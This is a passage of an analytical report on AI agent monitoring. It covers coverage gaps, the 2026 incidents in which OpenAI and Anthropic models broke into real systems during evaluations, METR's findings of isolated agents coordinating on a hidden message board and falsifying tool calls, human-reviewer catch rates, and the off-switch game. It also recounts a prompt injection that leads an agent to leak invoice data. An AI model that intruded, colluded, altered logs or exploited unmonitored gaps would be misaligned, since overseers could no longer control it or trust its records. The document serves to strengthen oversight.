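The second company scores much better on McCann's measure because only 1% of its sessions contain a gap, even though an agent there could carry out a whole attack unseen. At the first company, the monitor would almost certainly see part of a long attack. Using the 1% as an estimate of risk also assumes that attacks are equally likely in every session. If an agent or an attacker can find out which sessions go uninspected, the share of attacks that go unseen could be far higher.

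McCann proposes having a single component perform every action and record it in the process, so that nothing can happen without a record. This would remove the need for a separate count, but McCann acknowledges that most existing agent software would need rebuilding to work this way. The record could still omit details, such as the files a shell command changes.

### The 99.9% figure and the Hugging Face breach

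In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs that its models were misbehaving. The rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while taking cybersecurity tests in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the tests would measure the models' full abilities. Charnock and colleagues point out that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning along with its actions, did not run on these tests.

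The breach doesn't show that the 99.9% figure was wrong, because the tests weren't part of internal coding traffic. It does show how much depends on the denominator. The numbers in this example are made up:

| Type of work | Agent actions | Inspected | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal coding | 1,000,000 | 999,000 | 99.9% |
| Training runs with tools | 300,000 | 240,000 | 80% |
| Evaluations with tools | 200,000 | 0 | 0% |
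| All | 1,500,000 | 1,239,000 | 82.6% |

This company could truthfully report 99.9% coverage of internal coding. A reader who applied that figure to all its agents would be off by 17 percentage points and would not know that the evaluations went unmonitored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the tests at OpenAI involved tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days.

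Even the 82.6% depends on choices about how to measure coverage. Counting sessions or words of model output instead of actions would give a different figure. A simple count also gives the same weight to an agent that formats a spreadsheet and one that can reach a production server. "Inspected" can also mean different things, because strong monitors are expensive and developers often apply a cheap one broadly and save the strong one for work they consider risky. If a cheap filter reads everything and a capable model reads 2% of it, a company could report either 100% or 2%. Reporting coverage separately for each type of work and each monitor is more informative.

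OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains how the gap arose. The company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal deployments of its most advanced models and major training runs. The monitoring was "not applied to all inference and training runs using tools", where inference means running a model after or outside training. The same kind of reasoning exempts edits inside a project from auto mode's classifier. If work exempted for seemingly sensible reasons turns out to be dangerous, no monitor is there to catch the mistake.

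In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments, Codex's Auto-review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested. If these assessments are right, the main problem was that capable monitors weren't running where they were needed, and a more accurate monitor for coding traffic would not have helped.

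The first claim calls for caution because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident, when it already knew what kind of behaviour to look for. An alert also doesn't stop anything unless someone acts on it. OpenAI had some warning even without the chain-of-thought monitors. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to one of these cybersecurity tests, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

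OpenAI has since changed its rule to require monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. For Astra, a more capable model, the requirement covers all use with tools. Because the rule depends on the model and its tools rather than the team or product, it should cover new kinds of work without anyone having to add them to a list.

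Detectors that inspect a model's internal activity run on everything the model writes and pass possible problems to more capable automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging concerning activity. If the activity looks like a serious security violation and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

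OpenAI is also adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work, and decoys that set off an alarm when an agent touches them. Decoys help measure the monitor's coverage because they don't depend on it. If an agent touches a decoy and the monitor has no record of that agent, the developers have found a gap in coverage.

These changes are substantial, but requiring monitoring doesn't measure how much activity is actually monitored. OpenAI describes monitoring all work that uses tools as a goal. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which gives the company a reason to exempt whatever looks safe. Weaker models may also fall outside the new rule.

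### Anthropic's gap in the same place

Anthropic reported three incidents in July 2026 in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside company's test environment had internet access by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that its earlier work on containing and monitoring agents had "missed" evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally only used software to review a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

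So both companies had left much of their testing unmonitored, even though these tests involved instructing models with reduced safeguards to attack computer systems. This may be because people think of a test as contained, and so think it needs less monitoring than an agent with access to the company's code.

A random sample of sessions is more likely to catch an incident that involves many of them. McCann's formula works well here, because random sampling makes the gaps independent. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If a company reviewed a random 1% of its transcripts, the chance that it would read at least one of 700 agents' transcripts is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. For an incident with a single agent, the chance is 1%.

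Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its advanced agents. It has also built a classifier that can block a model's attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs. It is building controls into the systems employees use to access its models, to stop them from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. Like OpenAI's new rule, these controls tie protection to the model.

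### An investigation that measured its own coverage

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents in the Hugging Face incident had behaved. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. The investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, and they estimated how much of the agents' activity these records contained.

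They drew a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. The board was a separate record from the transcripts, so this was log matching on a small scale. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that their transcripts covered only "a bit over 90%" of the activity itself. Most transcripts were missing small pieces, partly because containers had reset, and some ended early.

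If 91 of the 100 sampled messages had appeared in the transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 84% to 95%. The sample also excludes messages that agents sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same service, and the agents also used some outside services. If the board held 95% of the service's unauthorised messages and the transcripts covered 90% of those, the investigators could trace about 86% of the service's unauthorised messages to an action.

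METR reports several other limits:

| Limit | What the investigators did or concluded |
|---|---|
| Transcripts had no times for individual actions | They estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI |
| Over 7% of transcripts contained falsified tool calls | The ones they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out that agents had successfully altered logs |
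| They could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents involved | OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either |
| They could not search OpenAI's systems directly | They asked OpenAI for more data, and received it several times |
| The transcripts were too long for people to read | They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them |

The last serious limit is that the AI analysts made errors the investigators did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

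Stating such limits can help investigators get more data, as well as warn readers. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in a draft report that their data was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. OpenAI might not have done this if the draft had described only the agents' behaviour.

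### What developers publish

Developers publish much less about the coverage of their own monitors. Charnock and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that developers do not disclose what share of their internal agent activity they monitor. OpenAI's 99.9% is a rare public figure, and it applies to one type of work. Anthropic gives no number for its "most other forms". In an earlier risk document, Anthropic said it hoped to "improve the coverage of internal monitoring", but without a published baseline outsiders can't tell how much it has improved.

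A risk report can also disclose a gap as a count instead of a share. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an example from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Filters meant to block help with making biological weapons did not run on the 133 million chats between May 2025 and April 2026. These filters check text rather than agents' actions, but the case shows that a gap can last for eleven months at a company that takes the risk seriously. The count indicates the gap's scale, but readers would need the total number of chats to work out the share.

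Charnock and colleagues want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and check monitoring coverage. The evaluators would look at the share of traffic the company monitors or exempts, and at the rules for which monitor reads what. They would also send agent traffic through the live system to see whether the monitor picks it up. Charnock and colleagues recommend doing this continuously because companies change their monitoring often, and findings can soon be out of date. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

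Publishing detailed coverage figures could help an attacker, or a model that has read them, find the gaps. That is a good reason to withhold the exact settings that exempt an agent from monitoring, but a weaker reason to withhold overall figures for coding, training and evaluations, which reveal little about how to avoid a monitor. A company could publish the overall figures and show the details only to evaluators. If it finds that a whole type of work has 0% coverage, monitoring that work would be better than keeping the gap secret.

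## How well human reviewers catch what is escalated to them

A company that knows which actions its monitor could not inspect can send them to a human reviewer. This helps only if the reviewer stops harmful actions that the monitor would have let through. The largest test of people approving an agent's commands gives little reason to assume that reviewers will do so.

### One dangerous command per session

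For this test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment and answered Claude Code's permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

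The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest from the start. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews, but knew of no measured fatigue curve for people who review agents' actions. Anthropic's two figures provide some evidence, but they don't show after how many prompts people stop reading.

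### What the person adds to the checker

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows from these numbers:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 11%. Blocking every command that either the tester or auto mode objected to would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

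The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's. The shortfall is hard to attribute to chance. Some commands probably look less alarming than others to both people and models.

The table also shows that if every command auto mode blocked had gone to a tester for a final decision, and the tester had responded in the same way, 800 of the 937 would have run. A tester who knew that a checker had flagged the command would probably have looked more carefully, but the study didn't test this.

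The study has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results when it made auto mode the default. The testers had none of their own projects at risk. The danger was also apparent from the commands themselves, which favors an automated checker. Auto mode did much worse on AmPermBench's deliberately ambiguous tasks.

Each prompt showed the tester the whole dangerous command, so the study measured whether people paid attention, not whether they could judge an action with evidence missing. An escalated action is harder to judge because evidence is missing, but it can come with a warning, which these testers didn't have.

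Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

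### Single prompts and whole plans

Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts, but most of the commands are harmless, so the low rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely.

Some of this difference may arise because a plan covers many steps. A user who had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step would reject a 16-step plan about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Users also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. A 39% rejection rate therefore doesn't show that people would catch a dangerous step more often in a plan than in a prompt. An experiment that hid one dangerous step in each plan could settle this.

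It still makes sense to ask people about larger pieces of work, such as plans, because plans come up less often than commands, are easier to read, and arrive when the user expects to make a decision. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 software engineers who use coding agents. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened.

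But approving a plan doesn't cover what happens if the agent departs from it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer can't spot the problem from the original plan and the final request alone, and needs to know how the agent made the file.

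### Alarm fatigue and automation bias in medicine

Hospitals have long relied on busy staff to respond to automated warnings. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms from patient monitors were false, and intensive care nurses had to respond to 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. Staff who hear so many alarms may respond late or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue.

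Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for the causes of alert fatigue in the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The typical clinician accepted 19% of theirs. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who received four per visit would accept them at about a third the rate of a clinician who received one (0.7³ = 0.34). Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

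The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders also did not decline over time, which it would have if clinicians had just got used to them. These are only associations, and clinicians are often right to dismiss a reminder. Still, they suggest that designers should avoid having a monitor repeat its prompts. If a broken log leaves 200 actions without evidence, one question about the log is better than 200 separate prompts.

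Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

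Accuracy also fell when the AI missed a cancer, which is closer to a monitor raising no alert. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm comes from small or non-randomised studies. In a large randomised trial, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. So a tool can improve overall results even if its mistakes mislead its users.

### When harmful requests are common

People have blocked far more in experiments where they met harmful requests often:

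| Experiment | Reviewers | Harmful requests per person | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, basic prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The tasks differed too much for frequency to explain the whole gap, but people probably look harder when they keep finding problems. This gives some hope for escalation, if the actions sent to reviewers are riskier than average.

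The third experiment also gives reason to doubt that people reliably catch what is escalated to them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task, for example by reading private messages. For one group, a model handled the routine actions and escalated only 10 of the 18, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no more than the people who judged every action. The prompts described each action in plain language but didn't explain why the model had escalated it.

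Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions that went beyond its task, they approved 133 of 199. Some approvals may reflect what people actually wanted, since nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. But choosing "ask" gave much less protection than it might seem to.

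Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a prompt matters. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
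| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last version shows the reviewer that the attachment contains material built from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of organising them is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is a fall of 7.9 percentage points in harmful approvals, with an interval from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. When the harm depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the last two versions.

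### Telling reviewers what a tool could not see

Hossain and colleagues suggest sending a person the cases that a monitor can't decide, along with a note of what evidence is missing. They didn't test this, and no published experiment on agent monitors appears to have either. The most closely related studies suggest that a general warning is not enough.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with a coding agent. The researchers told all of them that the automated checks covered only basic functionality. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that those checks couldn't catch. The programmers left 43 of 71 such defects unfixed, and in 34 of those 43 cases they were confident that the code met its requirements.

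In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did at least some checking of their own, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could expose the defect. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would. A warning that the checks did not cover refunds might therefore have been more useful than the general warning. Every programmer received the general warning, so the study can't show whether it helped.

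A visible failure may prompt closer checking for a short time. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people.

*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) compared people who were told what information a tool lacked with people who weren't. In the study, 664 people predicted house prices with help from a model that lacked three of the eight facts they were shown about each house, such as the number of bathrooms. One group wasn't told this, another was told at the start, and a third was reminded with every house.

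The repeated reminders changed how people combined the model's estimate with the facts it lacked, but neither they nor the single notice significantly improved accuracy. The single notice made less experienced people less accurate. However, everyone could already see the missing facts and had practised with feedback, so many learned to use them without a reminder. Someone reviewing an agent's action, by contrast, would often have to find the missing facts first.

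Misplaced reassurance may do more harm than a vague warning does good. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model reviewed drafts with an error rate of 30%. It looked up at least one source figure in all 40 reviews when told the true rate, but looked up nothing in 29 of 40 when told the rate was 3%. This is only weak evidence about people, but it is a reason not to print a monitor's overall accuracy beside an action the monitor could not inspect.

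### What a handover should contain

A handover is the message that passes a decision to a person. For cleanup.sh, it might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| User's request | "Delete the temporary files" |
| Action | Run cleanup.sh with the user's privileges |
| Not seen | The second script, which line 30 downloads and runs |
| Why | The second script is not on the machine yet |
| What could reveal it | Download the second script without running it, and read it |
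| Can it be undone? | Changes to project files: yes, from last night's backup. Changes to other files, or data sent elsewhere: no |

The first field quotes the user so the reviewer can compare the action with what the user asked for. The action should come from the monitor's own record, because the agent's description could be mistaken or manipulated. If the command changes after approval, the reviewer needs to see it again. Here, the agent should also run the copy of the second script the reviewer read, since the server could send a different one next time.

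The reason for the gap helps the reviewer decide how suspicious to be. A script is normally absent from the machine before it is downloaded, but it is much less normal for an agent to have deleted part of its log. The next field should let the reviewer get the evidence quickly, ideally with a single click. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check independently.

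Whether an action can be undone affects how carefully reviewers should check it and when they should be asked. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Records of what an agent did were clearly visible in 37 of them, the placement of checkpoints in only 6, and a way to recover from mistakes in only 2. They argue for review before steps that are hard to reverse, since asking about a payment after it has gone out is too late.

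The reviewer also needs more choices than "approve" and "deny". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends separate options for denying one action and ruling out an entire approach. In this example, the reviewer might refuse to let the agent run the downloaded script but still want it to delete the temporary files another way. A button to fetch the script first would let the reviewer read it before deciding.

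A reviewer would need almost three hours a day to check the 300 uninspected actions in the earlier example, assuming 33 seconds each, the median for Hossain and colleagues' last version. That estimate excludes any time spent fetching evidence.

### When the person sees no more than the monitor

One objection to escalation is that the person often has the same incomplete evidence as the monitor. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so a user who sees only that line has no better basis for approving it than the monitor does.

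Whether the objection holds depends on what is missing:

| Missing evidence | Best way to get it |
|---|---|
| What the user wanted | Ask the user |
| Who owns a file or a job | Look it up, or ask a colleague if there is no record |
| The text of a script | Have software fetch it for the monitor |
| What a command will change | Run it in a container that the system can restore |
| Log entries that the agent deleted | Look for a separate record, which may not exist |

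People have the clearest advantage when the missing information is what they themselves want. In Yang and colleagues' tests of permission checkers, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. A real user could often have supplied the missing rule in one sentence. Escalation helps only if the question reaches someone who knows the answer, and a security team on night duty may not know whose experiment files an agent is allowed to delete.

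When software can find the missing fact, it should do so before the case goes to a human reviewer. The reviewer may still need to interpret what it finds. If nobody can recover the evidence, a reviewer who approves the action is only guessing, so the safer default is to stop the action or have the agent do the task in a way that leaves a record.

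## How much to defer to humans as visibility falls

Whether to send an action to a person depends partly on how likely that person is to stop a harmful one. The earlier calculation for a monitor with two thresholds assumed a reviewer who is always right. A rule for real reviewers needs four quantities:

- p, the probability that the action is harmful, given what the monitor saw and which parts were missing
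- L, the loss if a harmful action runs
- r, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops
- c, the cost of one review

If the system allows the action, the expected loss is pL. If it asks a person, it pays c, and a harmful action still gets through with probability 1 − r, so the expected cost is

c + (1 − r)pL

Asking is therefore cheaper than allowing when

r × p × L > c

or, put another way, when p is above c/(rL). If the reviewer catches half as many harmful actions, the probability of harm has to be twice as high before a question is worth asking.

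In the earlier example of a company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day, 1% of the 300 uninspected actions and 0.02% of the 9,650 judged safe are harmful. Suppose a harmful action costs $10,000 and a review costs $5, including the cost of the interruption. The two lower catch rates in the table are those of Anthropic's paid testers, overall and after 50 or more prompts.

| Reviewer's catch rate | Threshold for p | Loss avoided per uninspected action reviewed | Loss avoided per "safe" action reviewed |
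|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05% | $100 | $2 |
| 13.6% | 0.37% | $13.60 | $0.27 |
| 5% | 1% | $5 | $0.10 |

At 13.6%, the company should review the uninspected actions, spending $1,500 a day to avoid $4,080 in expected losses. At 5%, reviewing them only breaks even. Reviewing the actions judged safe isn't worth $5 each, even with a perfect reviewer.

These results depend on the 1% estimate. If 0.2% of the uninspected actions are harmful, reviewing them is worthwhile only when r is above 25%. The company can measure its own r as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing reviewers a dangerous command that will never run.

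The rule leaves out the acceptable work that reviewers stop by mistake. If a reviewer stops a share f of acceptable actions, and each mistake costs b, then asking is worthwhile when

r × p × L > c + (1 − p) × f × b

With the best prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, reviewers stopped 75.8% of harmful requests and 14.2% of harmless ones. If b is $50, wrongly stopped work adds about $7 to the cost of reviewing an uninspected action, far less than the $75.80 in losses avoided. Delay can matter more, because a question asked at midnight might hold up a job until morning. If that costs $200, the threshold for p rises above 2.6% even with this better reviewer.

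### More questions can stop less harm

The rule treats r as fixed, but r may fall as staff get more questions. Suppose the company sends all 9,950 actions without an alert to the same staff, and the staff's catch rate drops from 13.6% to 5%. They would stop about 0.25 harmful actions a day, compared with 0.41 if they reviewed only the 300 uninspected ones. The reviews would also cost $49,750 a day instead of $1,500.

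Turan models this with a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first C reviews and then gets steadily worse:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of reviews so far. In a simulation with 125 mostly difficult actions and C set at 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the guard escalated everything. The best policy escalated 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. This pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges.

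Each extra question makes the reviewer slightly worse at all the others. The 300 uninspected actions carry $30,000 of expected harm a day. If one more question lowers r by 0.01 percentage points, it lets through another $3 of that harm, so asking it costs $8 instead of $5. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation" and lists fatigue from repeated approval requests among its causes. It also warns that the problem can develop long before anything visibly fails, which is another reason to keep measuring r.

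### Alternatives to asking a person

A person is only one possible source of information about an action. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) describes three ways to improve the evidence before a decision: acquiring missing information, presenting available information in a more revealing form, and probing a system to see how it responds. For cleanup.sh, these might mean downloading the second script without running it, listing the files it would delete, and running it in a container.

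One way to compare such options is by the value of information, which is the expected loss from the best decision available now minus the expected loss from deciding after getting the information, including any loss from getting it. A fact that couldn't change the decision has no value. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark for agents that ask people questions, therefore includes control cases in which the hidden fact leaves the best plan unchanged.

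Here are the options for one uninspected action with a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss. The last two columns give each option's expected cost if wrongly stopping an acceptable action costs $50 or $500.

| Option | Price | Harmful actions stopped | Acceptable actions stopped | Cost if b = $50 | Cost if b = $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | $0 | 0% | 0% | $100 | $100 |
| Refuse | $0 | 100% | 100% | $50 | $495 |
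| Ask a hurried reviewer | $5 | 13.6% | 3% | $93 | $106 |
| Ask a well-informed reviewer | $5 | 75.8% | 14.2% | $36 | $99 |
| Use a stronger monitor on the same record | $0.50 | 50% | 20% | $60 | $150 |
| Fetch the evidence and use the existing monitor | $0.10 | 90% | 0.4% | $10 | $12 |
| Run the action reversibly and judge the result | $0.50 | 90% | 1% | $11 | $15 |

The rates for the two reviewers come from the studies described earlier, and 3% is the share of permission prompts that Claude Code's users reject. The rates for a reversible run are close to what CAPER achieved. The prices and the stronger monitor's rates are made up, but a stronger monitor that reads the same incomplete record still has to guess about what the record leaves out.

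Fetching the evidence has the highest value in both columns, about $39 and $88, followed by a reversible run. A well-informed reviewer is worth $13 when b is $50 and almost nothing when b is $500. The hurried reviewer and the stronger monitor have negative value in both cases. When refusing costs $50, it is much cheaper than asking someone who approves almost everything.

Whether to try a stronger monitor or a question to the user first depends on what is missing. The monitor helps more when the evidence is present but hard to interpret, and the question helps more when the user's wishes are unclear. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents ask a question only when the expected benefit exceeded the burden on the user. Across four tasks, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method consistently matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

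An agent often doesn't need to ask first if the user can easily correct a mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the value of asking with the value of acting and being corrected afterwards. For example, if an agent might give a file the wrong name, and renaming it costs 50 cents of the user's time while asking costs $5, then asking isn't worthwhile even if the mistake is certain.

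Hedwig, the coding agent built by Shukla and colleagues, has a setting between allowing an action and asking first, in which the action runs but appears in a summary for the developer to inspect later. This suits reversible actions. Hedwig also learns from past approvals when to ask, which is riskier. Its evaluation treated an approval rate of 90% or more as a preference for fewer questions, and Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts. A system that learned from those approvals might ask less often because users had stopped reading the prompts.

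### Learning to defer

In the table, each reviewer's catch rate is the same for every kind of action. Chow's rule makes a similar simplification by giving every abstention the same penalty. Learning-to-defer methods instead estimate how well the person would do on each case.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects skin cancer but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. A rule based only on the model's confidence would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

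Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best policy when all mistakes cost the same and asking is free. It defers on a case x when

P(the person is right | x) ≥ P(the model's best answer is right | x)

The person may have information that the model lacks, and the method can also include a cost for asking.

An agent monitor therefore has to estimate r separately for different kinds of action. Suppose two uninspected actions each have a 0.5% chance of causing a $10,000 loss. One is a deletion the user may not have wanted, and the user would catch 60% of such mistakes. The other is a disguised script, and reviewers catch 5% of those. A $5 review avoids $30 of expected loss in the first case and $2.50 in the second, so only the deletion should go to a person.

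Mozannar and Sontag also show why it can help to train a model to complement its reviewer. In their illustration, a person is reliable on one of two groups of cases, and a simple classifier trained on all the cases does badly on both. The classifier does better if it is trained to focus on the group where the person is weak. In Anthropic's study, 110 of the 1,053 dangerous commands got past both the testers and auto mode. A monitor trained this way would prioritize commands like those, because a person is unlikely to catch them.

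Training data is hard to get because developers need examples of reviewers' decisions on actions with known outcomes, and harmful actions are rare. A reviewer's catch rate can also change during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang and Rosewarne, 2026) addresses this by having the system also consider the person's cumulative workload. The method beat earlier ones on a benchmark with fatigue curves ranging from nearly flat to steep. But no such method can respond to a gap in visibility that leaves no trace in its input.

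### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of when a machine benefits from letting a person stop it. In the model, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or stop it.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 99% chance of being acceptable, which would gain $50, and a 1% chance of being harmful, which would lose $10,000. The expected value of acting is 0.99 × $50 − 0.01 × $10,000 = −$50.50, and switching off is worth zero. If the robot waits for a human who always makes the right choice, waiting is worth $49.50. If the human approves every acceptable action but stops only 13.6% of harmful ones, waiting is worth −$36.90, so the robot should switch itself off. Waiting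 is better than switching off only if the human stops more than half of the harmful actions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's best choice on its own is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises with the action's true value. Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deference is more valuable when the robot is more uncertain, and less valuable when the human's decisions are only loosely related to what is good. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

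The formula helps explain why lower visibility doesn't always justify more deference. Missing evidence makes the monitor more uncertain, which raises σ². But if the reviewer lacks the same evidence, approval depends less on whether the action is harmful, which lowers π′. If approval is unrelated to harm, waiting for it can't be better than choosing the better of acting and switching off.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfect, a robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain will ask so often that it becomes inefficient.

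The original model probably overstates how reliable human reviewers are. It assumes that people err mainly when little is at stake, but Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands. It also assumes that the human knows the action's value.

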